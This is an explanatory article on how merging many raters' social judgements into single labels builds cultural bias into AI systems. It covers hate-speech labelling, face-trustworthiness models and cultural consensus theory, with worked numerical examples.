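# Cultural bias in AI systems that assume a single shared view of social judgements

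## How many people's judgements become one label

Many AI systems judge people and what they do, such as how trustworthy a face looks, what emotion an expression shows, whether a post is hateful, or whether an act is wrong. To build such a system, a company or research team asks raters (many papers call them annotators) to judge thousands of items, reduces the answers on each item to one value, the single label, and trains a model to reproduce it. This method suits questions with one right answer that raters sometimes miss. When groups of people hold different standards, the model may apply one group's standard, or a blend that no group holds, to everybody. This is a cultural bias, and it can arise even when every rater answers honestly and carefully.

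### Between fact and taste

A social judgement is a judgement about a person, expression or act whose correctness depends at least partly on the views of some group of people. A person's age doesn't depend on anyone's views. If ten raters guess that a woman is 40 and her birth certificate shows she is 52, all ten are wrong, however many others agree with them. Liking an abstract painting is a matter of personal taste, so nobody is mistaken for liking one that others don't. Whether a remark is an insult falls between these two cases. A newcomer can get it wrong by not knowing the standards of a particular town or faith, but those standards are the local people's own, and the answer may differ in the next town.

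Two psychology experiments give rough values on this scale. In both, people rated the same pictures twice, because a single rating cannot separate a lasting preference from a slip. Shared taste is the variation that arises because some pictures score higher than others with everyone. Private taste is the variation that arises when a particular rater responds to a particular picture in an unusual way both times. The private share is the private variation divided by the sum of the two. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had women in Vienna rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Among those told to follow their own taste, the private share for the artworks was 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.46), or 74%. For the attractiveness of the faces it was 36%.

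*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) applied the same measure to several traits, with ten students rating each. For unfamiliar faces, a shared standard explained 82% of the stable variation in ratings of age, 59% for trustworthiness and 18% for resemblance to the rater's own mother or father. As expected for a social judgement, raters agreed much less on trustworthiness than on age, but much more than on parental resemblance, where the answer differs for each rater. Nearly all the raters were White undergraduates at one English university, so the 59% doesn't show whether people elsewhere would share their standard.

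### From items to a score

Turning opinions into training data takes a series of choices. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) maps them using 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers. The first choice is what to show the raters, including how long each passage should be. One interviewee, who studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, switched to longer passages because raters agreed more on them, but a sexual remark repeated three times was then counted only once.

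Then the team picks its raters, who may be specialists, crowdworkers or, increasingly, other AI models. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), three to five people commonly rate each item. Dataset builders usually merge the answers before publishing and often keep no lasting identifier for each rater, so nobody outside the project can recover the individual answers.

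Before merging ratings, most teams check quality by measuring how far the raters agree. Harvey and colleagues object that agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because raters can share a misreading. Raters may also agree less than a high score suggests. Cronbach's alpha, a popular statistic, measures how reliable the average rating is, and it rises with the number of raters. Kramer and colleagues point out that 80 raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 would still reach an alpha of 0.90, which many readers would take for strong consensus.

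The team then combines the answers. For categories, the most common method is majority vote, which keeps the answer that most raters gave. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in African languages with three or four raters per post. Two votes out of three, or three out of four, settled the label. When four raters split evenly, the builders chose "hate" over the other options. For numerical scales, the usual method is averaging. A third option is the soft label, which keeps the proportions. If two raters out of three call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the label is 67% hateful and 33% offensive. Three of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one label per item for the next step of their project.

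The team then trains the model to match these labels as closely as possible. To test the model, the team scores it on items that were not in its training data, counting an output as correct if it matches the combined answer.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that 20% of a large pool of raters always call a certain kind of post offensive, say jokes about a saint, and the other 80% never do. Three raters, drawn at random, judge each post. The label comes out "offensive" when at least two of them belong to the 20%. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and the chance of all three is 0.2³ = 0.008, which makes 10.4% in total. The natural remedy would seem to be more raters. It makes things worse:

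| Raters per post | Posts with no rater from the 20% | Posts labelled "offensive" | Score of a model that always answers "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

When eleven raters judge each post, they almost always include someone from the minority, but the majority almost always outvotes them. The minority's view was most visible in the labels when each post had only one rater.

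Training removes what remains of the minority view. The model's input is the post, without any information about who rated it, so its most accurate prediction for every joke of this kind is "not offensive". A view held by a fifth of the raters shrinks to a tenth of the labels and to none of the model's decisions. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy score rises to 98.8% when each label combines eleven raters' judgements, although the model agrees with only 80% of the people in the pool and always disagrees with the rest. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) point to the same inflation in practice, noting that accuracy scores drop considerably once researchers count the disagreement among raters instead of averaging it away.

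Soft labels avoid the shrinkage because the average soft label for these jokes stays at 20% offensive however many raters judge each post, and a model can learn that figure. But a platform that removes only posts above 50% will still leave all the jokes up, and the figure doesn't identify who the 20% are.

Averaging distorts judgements in a different way. Suppose half the raters score a face 20 out of 100 for trustworthiness and the other half score it 80. The mean is 50, a score that no rater gave. A model trained to minimise squared error will also settle on 50, because its average squared error there is 900, compared with 1,800 at either 20 or 80. A second face that every rater scored 50 would get the same label, and the model would learn to treat the two faces alike.

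### Why raters disagree

Whether any of this is a loss depends on why the raters differ. Some disagreements are mistakes, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong box or skims the instructions. Others reflect personal differences that are unrelated to group membership. The rest reflect differences between groups, such as countries, religions or races. Vague instructions and ambiguous items make all three kinds more likely.

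*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two with a pair of raters who judge comments on two occasions. One rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times, and the other finds it inoffensive both times. Each stands by the answer on later review, so they have different thresholds. Both think "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" is inoffensive, but one marks it offensive on the first occasion and later disowns that answer. The first round alone would look the same in both cases, with one vote each way.

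Mistakes are common enough to matter, but they don't explain all disagreement between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers, over 30% of examples contain disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports an estimate that pure error accounts for less than a quarter of those cases. Chew and colleagues reanalysed a dataset in which four raters labelled 500 items and reviewed the answers two months later. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error when answers were compared with the consensus, partly because the measure of ambiguity came from the same labels. But they had fewer errors than other items when answers were compared with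 what each rater later affirmed, because people stood by answers that the consensus counted as wrong. This result is only suggestive for social judgements, since there were just four raters and the task was a logical one, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Two or three raters per item are not enough to separate these sources of disagreement. In the pool described earlier, 20% of people always object to the jokes. Compare it with a pool in which everyone shares one standard but clicks "offensive" by mistake one time in five. If three people are drawn at random to rate each post, then in both pools 51.2% of posts will get no "offensive" votes, 38.4% will get one, 9.6% two and 0.8% three. We therefore cannot tell from the vote counts whether the dissent is conviction or noise. The counts would also be the same whether the convinced 20% all belonged to one church or had nothing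 in common.

Researchers can't tell a rater's mistake from a sincere view unless they ask the same person again or follow that person across many similar items. Harvey and colleagues cite a count which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported re-asking the same raters. Researchers also need several members of each group, and a record of who gave each answer, to tell personal differences from group differences. When three people rate a post, a group will often have only one member among them, and one person's answer cannot show what the group thinks. Pandita and colleagues ran simulations on two datasets with unusually many raters to find when a test could distinguish a faithful copy of the raters from a slightly corrupted one. Measures that compare the spread of answers did so most efficiently with 40 to 100 raters per item.

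Even a well-established group difference is an average, and Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming it applies to each individual. They also note that group effects depend on the task. Gender, race and politics are linked to differences in judgements of hate speech, but they often explain little in less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are.

### Who the raters are and whom the label misrepresents

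Munir and colleagues collected their 346 papers from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 72.8% focused on the Global North or on "WEIRD" settings (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), and 10.1% on the Global South. Where a study focused is only a rough guide to where its raters live, and a search limited to prestigious English-language conferences will miss some work from elsewhere. But the review also gives reasons to expect a real imbalance. Labelling platforms are designed for desktop computers, while around 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. Workers who fear losing their pay may also guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view, so recruiting in more countries may not bring in a wider range of standards.

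Munir and colleagues conclude that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, though "male" fits some datasets badly. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that the raters for SBIC, a set of posts rated for offensiveness, were 55% women, 82% White, 4% Black, 63% liberal and 20% conservative. If three raters were drawn at random from such a pool for each post, with the work shared evenly, 11.5% of posts would have at least one Black rater and about one in 200 would have a Black majority. The same odds would apply to posts that insult Black people. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out more generally that majority vote often hides the opinion of the group a statement targets.

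A numerical minority of raters, meaning whoever has fewer votes in a given pool, is therefore different from a social minority, meaning a group with a weak position in society at large. Black raters in SBIC were both. Conservatives there were outnumbered three to one, though few would call them a social minority in the United States. A group with a weaker social position can also be the majority in a pool. In the pool that *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined, women and members of Generation Z were in the majority, and the rules that best predicted their safety judgements were closer to those for the majority vote. Outnumbered raters are not always outvoted, since a small group may give the same answers as everyone else. When *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared raters' individual answers with the combined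 labels, agreement averaged 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences were not statistically significant.

When a group does judge differently, a single label can misrepresent it in three ways. The label can leave out the group's view, as happened to the 20% in the first example. It can combine that view with others into a middle value that nobody gave, like the 50. Or someone can treat the combined answer as correct and count the group's view as an error.

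This last form affects both people and models. A family of statistical methods dating back to 1979 assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each rater departs from it. As Xu and Jurgens explain, these methods attribute dissent to unreliability. Raters who consistently object to jokes about a saint would therefore be scored as unreliable, and their answers would count for less on every item. Cultural consensus theory can instead allow for several sets of shared answers, and per-rater models predict what each rater would say. In research cited by Harvey and colleagues, managers also treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Belay and colleagues, working with 40 datasets, grouped raters by how they answered to keep minority viewpoints in the model, but then graded the results against the majority vote.

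## First impressions of faces: a model of the average viewer

People judge a stranger's character from the face within a fraction of a second. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (Sutherland and Young, 2022), a review of the research, describes these impressions as having limited accuracy at best, yet they can predict decisions as serious as a death sentence. AI systems can learn to predict the impressions. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected more than a million ratings of faces, a dataset they call One Million Impressions, and trained a model on the averages. At least 30 people rated each face on each trait, compared with the three to five raters per item that are common. Even with that many ratings, a single averaged label leaves out how the raters differed.

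### From a face to a predicted rating

Peterson and colleagues generated faces of people who don't exist with StyleGAN2, a neural network trained on 70,000 photographs to produce realistic portraits. From about 10,000 candidates, they kept the first 1,004 without obvious flaws. They recruited 4,157 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each session, a rater judged 100 faces on one attribute, using a slider with ends such as "not trustworthy" and "trustworthy", and judged 20 of them a second time to check consistency. The team gave no definitions, so each rater decided what "trustworthy" meant.

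The 34 attributes include nearly factual ones, such as age and weight, and social judgements, such as trustworthiness and masculinity. They also include "familiar" and "looks like you", which only the individual rater can judge.

StyleGAN2 represents a face as 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂. They have no names like "smile" or "jaw width", but together they determine the whole picture. For each attribute, the model predicts a face's average rating, y, with a weighted sum:

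y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

The baseline w₀ is the same for every face. Each other weight sets how much the prediction rises or falls as the matching number increases. The equation has no term for the viewer, and the raters' judgements affect it only through their average.

Ordinary regression would have to estimate 513 values from about 900 training faces, so it could easily fit quirks of those particular faces. Peterson and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and makes the model less sensitive to those quirks. They chose λ and scored the model by training it on nine tenths of the faces, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

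The team also used the weights to change faces. Adding a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to a face's 512 numbers and redrawing the picture gives a similar face that looks more trustworthy to the average rater. The team tested this in 20 further experiments with 1,000 people, covering ten attributes on both artificial and real faces. Ratings rose steadily with the size of the change in every experiment except the one on making real faces look more familiar.

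### A ceiling on accuracy

For most attributes, the model accounted for between 50% and 80% of the variation in average ratings between faces. It did worse on "typical", "familiar" and "gay". A low score could mean that the model is poor, or that the raters agreed so little that their average is mostly chance. To tell these apart, Peterson and colleagues calculated split-half reliability. They divided each face's ratings at random into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across all the faces. They repeated this with 100 random splits and took the mean of the squared correlations. A model trained on average ratings can hardly be expected to predict them well for an attribute with low reliability.

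This ceiling is somewhat low because each half contains only about 15 raters, which makes its averages noisier than the full averages the model had to predict. A very good model could therefore score above the ceiling.

"Familiar" and "looks like you" had the smallest gaps between the model's score and the ceiling, although both were hard to predict. A face looks familiar to one rater because it resembles a cousin and to another because it resembles a former teacher. These personal reasons cancel out in the average, leaving the small part of the judgement that raters share, perhaps because some faces are closer to what most people see every day. The model captures nearly all of that part. Better image features or a more elaborate equation would hardly help, because the model lacks information about the rater.

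"Looks like you" is the stranger case, because raters should have no shared answer to it. Peterson and colleagues suggest that they do because the raters resembled each other more than the faces resembled each other. For this attribute, the model predicts how much a face resembles the typical member of the rater pool. The prediction will often be wrong for a rater who doesn't look like that typical member, even if the model comes close to its ceiling.

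### Whose average it is

Of the 4,157 raters, 2,935 described themselves as White (71%), 458 as Black (11%), 174 as East Asian, 70 as South Asian and 12 as Middle Eastern. If the work was evenly spread, only about one face in twelve had a Middle Eastern rater for any given attribute, including how well the words "Middle Eastern" fitted the face. Peterson and colleagues state that their model predicts impressions in a "mostly White, North American" population.

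The faces are skewed too, because StyleGAN2 produced too few Black ones. The model fell further short of its ceiling on the attribute "Black" than on most others. Peterson and colleagues think the choice of faces contributed more to this gap than the choice of raters, but they draw no firm conclusion.

They also warn that the ratings have "no necessary correspondence to the actual identities, attitudes, or competencies" of the people pictured. A model can correctly predict that raters will score a face 80 out of 100 for trustworthiness even if the person is untrustworthy. An employer who used such a score to screen applicants would be applying the raters' stereotypes, and the model's high accuracy would only mean that it applied them consistently.

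In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) point out that One Million Impressions, which two of them had worked on, could not model individual raters. They propose a way to visualize one person's mental image of a face. They also had 99 people judge 120 neutral faces. The raters' shared responses to the faces explained about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness.

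### How much disagreement follows national borders

If one average misrepresents many people, the next thing to find out is whether those people have a culture in common. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed ratings that 117 laboratories had collected from 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person scored 120 neutral faces on one of 13 traits, such as trustworthy, dominant or intelligent, and then scored them all again. As in Leder and colleagues' experiment on taste, the second round separates a lasting reaction to a particular face from inconsistency. Averaged over the traits, the variation in ratings divides as follows:

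| Source of variation | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | One person scores all faces higher than another does | 29.1% |
| Rater and face together | One person finds a particular face unusually trustworthy | 15.6% |
| Face | Some faces score higher with everyone | 10.0% |
| Country and region | People in one country score all faces higher | 2.1% |
| Country or region and face together | A particular face scores unusually high in one country | 1.1% |
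| Remainder | A rater gives the same face a 3 and later a 5 | 42.1% |

Country and region account for 3.2% overall, and for at most 5% on any single trait. Grouping people by language instead of country gave similarly low figures, as did analysing Asian, Black, Latino and White faces separately. Hester and colleagues then publicly registered a prediction that country and region would explain less than 8% in a second dataset, with 7,007 raters in 41 countries, and found that they explained 4.4%.

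The largest number in the table is the hardest to interpret. Two people can agree completely about which faces look more trustworthy while one gives mostly fives and the other mostly threes. Albohn and colleagues note that such a difference may only reflect how each person uses the scale. It would also make no difference to a system that ranks faces. The 15.6% measures personal disagreement about particular faces, and the 1.1% measures national disagreement about them. The gap between these two figures is smaller than it looks because variance is measured in squared units. After taking square roots, a typical personal reaction to a face is about four times as large as a typical national one, rather than fourteen times.

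As with Cronbach's alpha, averaging makes weak agreement look strong. Only 10% of the variation in single ratings depends on which face is shown. With 30 different raters per face, averaging shrinks the other 90% to 90 / 30 = 3, so the face accounts for 10 / (10 + 3), or 77%, of the variation in the averages. A model could predict these averages very well and still explain no more than a tenth of the variation in individual ratings. The faces in One Million Impressions are more varied, since they include children, so the shared part there is probably larger, but there will still be a gap between predicting average ratings and predicting individual ones.

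Estimates of shared taste vary considerably between studies. Kramer and colleagues' figure of 59% for trustworthiness leaves out raters' inconsistency and their general tendency to score high or low. Calculated the same way, Hester and colleagues' results give 10.0 / (10.0 + 15.6), or 39%, averaged over 13 traits, and Albohn and colleagues' results give less than 20% for trustworthiness. Personal taste plays a large part in all three studies, but how large appears to depend on the faces and raters.

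### Different weights on the same features

Two people who rate a face differently may respond to the same features to different degrees, or one may like exactly what the other dislikes. Measuring how much they differ doesn't distinguish these cases. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, set out to separate them using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes.

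Higashi's model places every picture on eight shared dimensions. From as few as 10 to 20 of a person's judgements, it infers a profile of four numbers, which it uses to predict how that person will judge other pictures. The simplest version ignores the profile and treats everyone alike. In a second version, the profile can strengthen or weaken the effect of each dimension but not reverse it. A third also allows reversals, so a feature that raises the average person's rating can lower someone else's. Higashi tested all the versions on people whose answers were not in the training data.

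For faces, different weights were usually enough to describe how individuals differed from the average viewer. In a set of attractiveness ratings by 2,501 people, the average rating of each face correlated at 0.590 with an individual's own ratings, and a profile based on 20 ratings raised this to 0.622. Allowing reversals added little or nothing in most of the face datasets. Since this comparison can miss reversals, Higashi also estimated raters' weights directly. Of the 2,501 people, 1.6% had weights that pointed against the average overall, and Higashi found no statistically significant reversals. In another dataset, none of the 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces had such weights.

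Artworks gave a different result. The 553 raters differed mainly in how they responded to abstract as opposed to figurative art, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the average. Raters were spread continuously along this scale rather than split into separate camps, and many fell on the opposite side because the average was close to the middle. Among 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks, 3.1% had weights that pointed against the average overall, compared with 9.6% of the first group. Higashi can't establish whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference.

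Even without reversals, people can disagree about particular faces. Suppose two raters both like smiles and youth, but one gives smiles three times as much weight as youth and the other does the opposite. They will disagree about whether a smiling older face is more attractive than an unsmiling young one. Averaging their ratings gives the two faces the same score, which matches neither rater's view. A single label can therefore misrepresent people even when they all like the same features.

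Higashi also found that the profiles held plenty of information about raters' taste but very little about their backgrounds. In the attractiveness data, a profile predicted 71% of the variation in how strongly people preferred male or female faces. But when Higashi used the profiles to guess which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a rater belonged to, the guesses were right 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In two other face datasets, the profiles revealed hardly anything about raters' race, region of ancestry, sex or age. This is good evidence that a demographic label is a poor substitute for asking someone's opinion. As Higashi acknowledges, groups may still differ on average, even if those differences explain little of the variation between people. The study was also exploratory, and Higashi settled on the possible patterns after analysing the first dataset.

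General-purpose chat models also rank faces much as the average viewer does. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate the attractiveness of the same 102 faces that Higashi's 2,501 raters had judged. The researchers all work for Qoves, which sells beauty advice. The models gave higher scores than people did and used a narrower range, but their rankings closely followed the human average. A user who asks such a model how attractive a face is gets something like that average, but even the exact average would correlate at only about 0.59 with a typical rater's own judgements.

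### What a small difference between countries leaves open

It is fair to infer from Hester and colleagues' 3.2% that a model of face impressions can't have much cultural bias of one kind, namely in how it ranks faces. Personal differences largely cancel out in an average but national differences don't, so for a model of averages we should compare the 10.0% that depends on the face and is shared everywhere with the 1.1% that is specific to a country or region. These figures imply that fully reliable averages from two countries in different regions would correlate at about 10.0 / (10.0 + 1.1), or 0.90, so a model trained in one country would rank faces much as people in the other do. Sutherland and Young also find broad agreement across cultures, and cite a study in which Americans agreed well with the Tsimane', a people in Bolivia who have no access to global media.

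People from different countries agree more about some traits than others. Fiala, Wacewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, had people in Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Turkey, Colombia, Vietnam and Czechia rate 195 photographs of White Czechs. They expected heavy users of social media to agree more across borders, but found no consistent sign of it. For men's faces, ratings from different countries correlated above 0.7 on attractiveness and above 0.3 on trustworthiness. Agreement on dominance varied more, and Vietnamese raters agreed with the others about women's dominance no better than chance. On most ratings, people agreed more with others from their own country than with foreigners, and the difference was largest for men's dominance, at 0.16.

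Translation may explain part of the Vietnamese result. One collaborator translated the survey into Vietnamese, and the team checked the wording with ChatGPT and Google Translate, so the raters may have been answering a slightly different question. But the result is also consistent with Sutherland and Young's review, which found that judgements of what someone is capable of, such as dominance and competence, vary more between cultures than judgements of whether someone means well. A model trained on American averages would therefore predict less reliably which faces look dominant to people in Hanoi than which look attractive to them.

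The samples behind the 3.2% were also limited, despite the number of countries. The raters' average age was 22.6, many were undergraduates, and only 1,300 of the 11,481 lived in Africa or in East and Southeast Asia. The researchers supplied the list of traits, and Sutherland and Young observe that most such lists come from Western culture. Analysing one trait at a time also can't detect differences in how traits go together. *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces* (2025) cites research in which Americans tended to see faces that looked socially competent as trustworthy too, while people in China did not.

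A bigger problem is that a country's average can hide a minority within it. Suppose that in every country 85% of people score a certain face 60 for trustworthiness and 15%, all members of one ethnic minority, score it 20. The average is 54 everywhere, so the countries don't differ. A model that predicts 54 is off by 6 points for the majority and by 34 for the minority. An analysis like Hester and colleagues' would count this gap as a difference between raters' reactions to the face, in the same row of the table as personal taste. They acknowledge that their method misses cultural variation within countries, and suggest that differences between rural and urban people, rich and poor, or liberals and conservatives might matter. The 15.6% is therefore an upper limit on lasting personal reactions to particular faces, because it includes an unknown amount of group difference.

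Williams and Garrido (2026), in *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements*, had 307 people in the United Kingdom rate 24 faces on six traits, then compared every possible pair of raters. Pairs of the same ethnicity judged the faces more alike, as did pairs with similar personalities. Both effects were small and about equally strong, with standardised coefficients of 0.17 to 0.18 for ethnicity and 0.14 to 0.19 for personality. Even with age, gender and region added, the analysis explained less than 8% of the variation in how alike two people's judgements were.

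The ethnicity result is also less informative about minorities than it sounds. Since 238 of the raters were White, over 97% of the same-ethnicity pairs were pairs of White people. The study therefore mainly shows that White British raters rate faces more similarly to each other than raters of different ethnicities do. With 25 Black and 27 Asian raters, it can't establish whether either group has its own standard.

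The choice of faces can also hide differences between groups. Cook and Over (2021), in *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?*, argue that researchers have overstated agreement by showing mostly White faces to mostly White raters. People's racial stereotypes differ, and pictures of White faces give those differences little chance to appear. This objection applies to Fiala and colleagues but not to Hester and colleagues, whose faces were evenly divided among four ethnic groups. However, Fiala and colleagues' narrow choice may also have lowered agreement, because faces that are all young, White and neutral have fewer visible differences for raters to agree about.

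Cook and Over describe one experiment in which White Americans judged Black faces to be more dominant than White or Korean ones, while Black Americans and Koreans judged them to be less dominant. Two groups in the same country therefore made opposite judgements of dominance, which is also the trait whose ratings vary most between countries. Higashi's direct check for reversals could not have detected this one because it used only ratings of attractiveness.

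In a pool like that of One Million Impressions, with more than six White raters for every Black one, the average would mostly reflect the White raters' judgements. If White raters scored Black faces 10 points higher than White faces for dominance and Black raters scored them 10 points lower, the average across the two groups would be 7.3 points higher. A model trained on that average would then predict that everyone sees Black faces as more dominant, including the Black viewers who see the opposite.

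The averages can't show whether this happened, but the individual ratings might. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues provide about 1.3 million raw judgements, as well as the averages, on *One Million Impressions*, the web page that accompanies the data. Researchers can search the raw judgements for several sets of shared answers instead of relying on one average.

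## A statistical model that allows several sets of shared answers

Anthropologists faced the problem of unknown local standards long before anyone trained a model on ratings. For example, a visitor who asks people in a town which diseases are contagious may get conflicting replies, without knowing the accepted answers or who knows them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement alone. The method, cultural consensus theory, infers a group's shared answers, called the answer key, and scores how closely each person follows it. The original version allows only one key, but later versions allow several and so might find groups whose differences are lost when labels are averaged.

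### Grading a test without an answer key

People who know the answers to a test agree with each other, while people who guess agree only by luck. Romney, Weller and Batchelder turn this into arithmetic. Each rater has a competence, D, which is the share of questions whose accepted answer the rater knows. On the other questions, the rater guesses among L options. The chance of giving the accepted answer is

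D + (1 − D) / L

A rater who knows 70% of the answers to a five-option test will get 0.7 + 0.3 / 5, or 76%, right.

Two raters, i and j, give matching answers if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and land on the same option. These chances add up to a match rate of

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

which rearranges to

DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1) / (L − 1)

A researcher can work out the right-hand side without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose three people take a true-false test. The first and second give the same answer to 86% of the questions, the first and third to 81.5%, and the second and third to 78%. The formula turns these rates into 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so the first person's competence is 0.9. The other two people's competences are 0.8 and 0.7. With more than three raters,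 there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

The model then weights each rater's answers by competence to work out the key. Suppose one rater with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and another with 0.2 answers "false". On a true-false question they are right 90% and 60% of the time, so the probability of these replies is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the answer is "true" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "true" is now 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%. By the same arithmetic, one rater at 0.8 outweighs five at 0.2 who give the opposite answer, whereas a majority vote would choose the five raters' answer.

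To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence from how often the students' answers matched, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The inferred answer key was right on 39 questions. It was wrong on one because most of the students believed a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The method recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true. This is a flaw in a quiz, but it suits research on social judgements, where the researcher wants to know the group's view.

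"Competence" is a misleading name in that setting. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture* and warn that a high score shows closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, not better cultural knowledge. Small differences in estimated competence may also mean nothing. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) cites evidence that the estimates vary, sometimes substantially, even among people who don't differ in competence.

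The method assumes that raters answer independently, that each has the same competence on every question, and that one answer key applies to everyone. Romney and colleagues calculate that if these assumptions hold, nine raters with an average competence of 0.7 are enough for at least a 95% chance of settling any given true-false question with 99% confidence. At an average of 0.5, it takes 23 raters. Both numbers are well above what is common in AI datasets. But if people do not all share one key, adding raters only makes the researcher more confident in the majority's key.

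### Six raters, two keys

In a small example where the assumption of a single set of shared answers fails, six people judge whether four posts are offensive, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Four of them answer according to key P and the other two according to key Q.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key P (four raters) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Key Q (two raters) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
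| Plain average | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Key inferred by the one-key method | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

To test for a single key, the researcher builds an agreement matrix, a table that shows the correlation between each pair of raters. Raters with the same key correlate at 1. A P rater and a Q rater match on two posts out of four, as two people tossing coins would on average, so their correlation is 0:

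| | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P₁** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **P₂** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **P₃** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **P₄** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Q₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Q₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much of the agreement each separate pattern accounts for, and they add up to the number of raters. Here they are 4, 2 and four zeros. The usual rule of thumb is to infer a single culture only if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. Here it is only twice the second, so the data don't meet that threshold.

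Suppose the researcher infers one key anyway. In the compact version that Pothugunta and Lalor use, each rater n has a loading, vₙ, on the first pattern. The rater's competence is the size of that loading divided by a high reference value (the 99th percentile of all the loadings), and the key is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence:

cₙ = |vₙ| / Q₉₉

key = Σ cₙRₙ / Σ cₙ

where Rₙ stands for the rater's answers. The loadings are 0.5 for each P rater and 0 for each Q rater, so the competences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the key is exactly P. The two Q raters agree with each other on every post, yet the method treats them as if they knew nothing.

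Plain averaging still partly reflects the minority's answers. The averaged answers correlate at 0.89 with P and 0.45 with Q, so a model trained on them would look good to four of the raters and poor to the other two. A more sophisticated method of finding a single answer key can therefore be worse for a minority than a simple mean.

The eigenvalue test catches this case only because the minority is large. When two keys are uncorrelated, the ratio of the eigenvalues equals the ratio of the group sizes. With ten P raters and three Q raters, the ratio is 3.3, so the data pass the test for a single culture even though the three Q raters get a competence of zero. The test would also miss any other minority of less than a quarter, including the 20% who object to jokes about a saint in the earlier example. If they agreed with the majority about other posts, the ratio would be even higher.

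### Disagreement that the one-key test misreads

Groups with opposite views can also pass the eigenvalue test. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, analysed US senators' votes on 19 questions of interest to trade unions. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, although Democrats and Republicans mostly voted against each other. This happened because one pattern could describe both parties, with a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. More than half of the competences were negative, which was the warning that the senators did not share one set of answers. Researchers therefore need to check the signs of the competences as well as the eigenvalue ratio. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula ignores the sign of a loading, so it would remove the negative values and give committed members of both parties a high competence.

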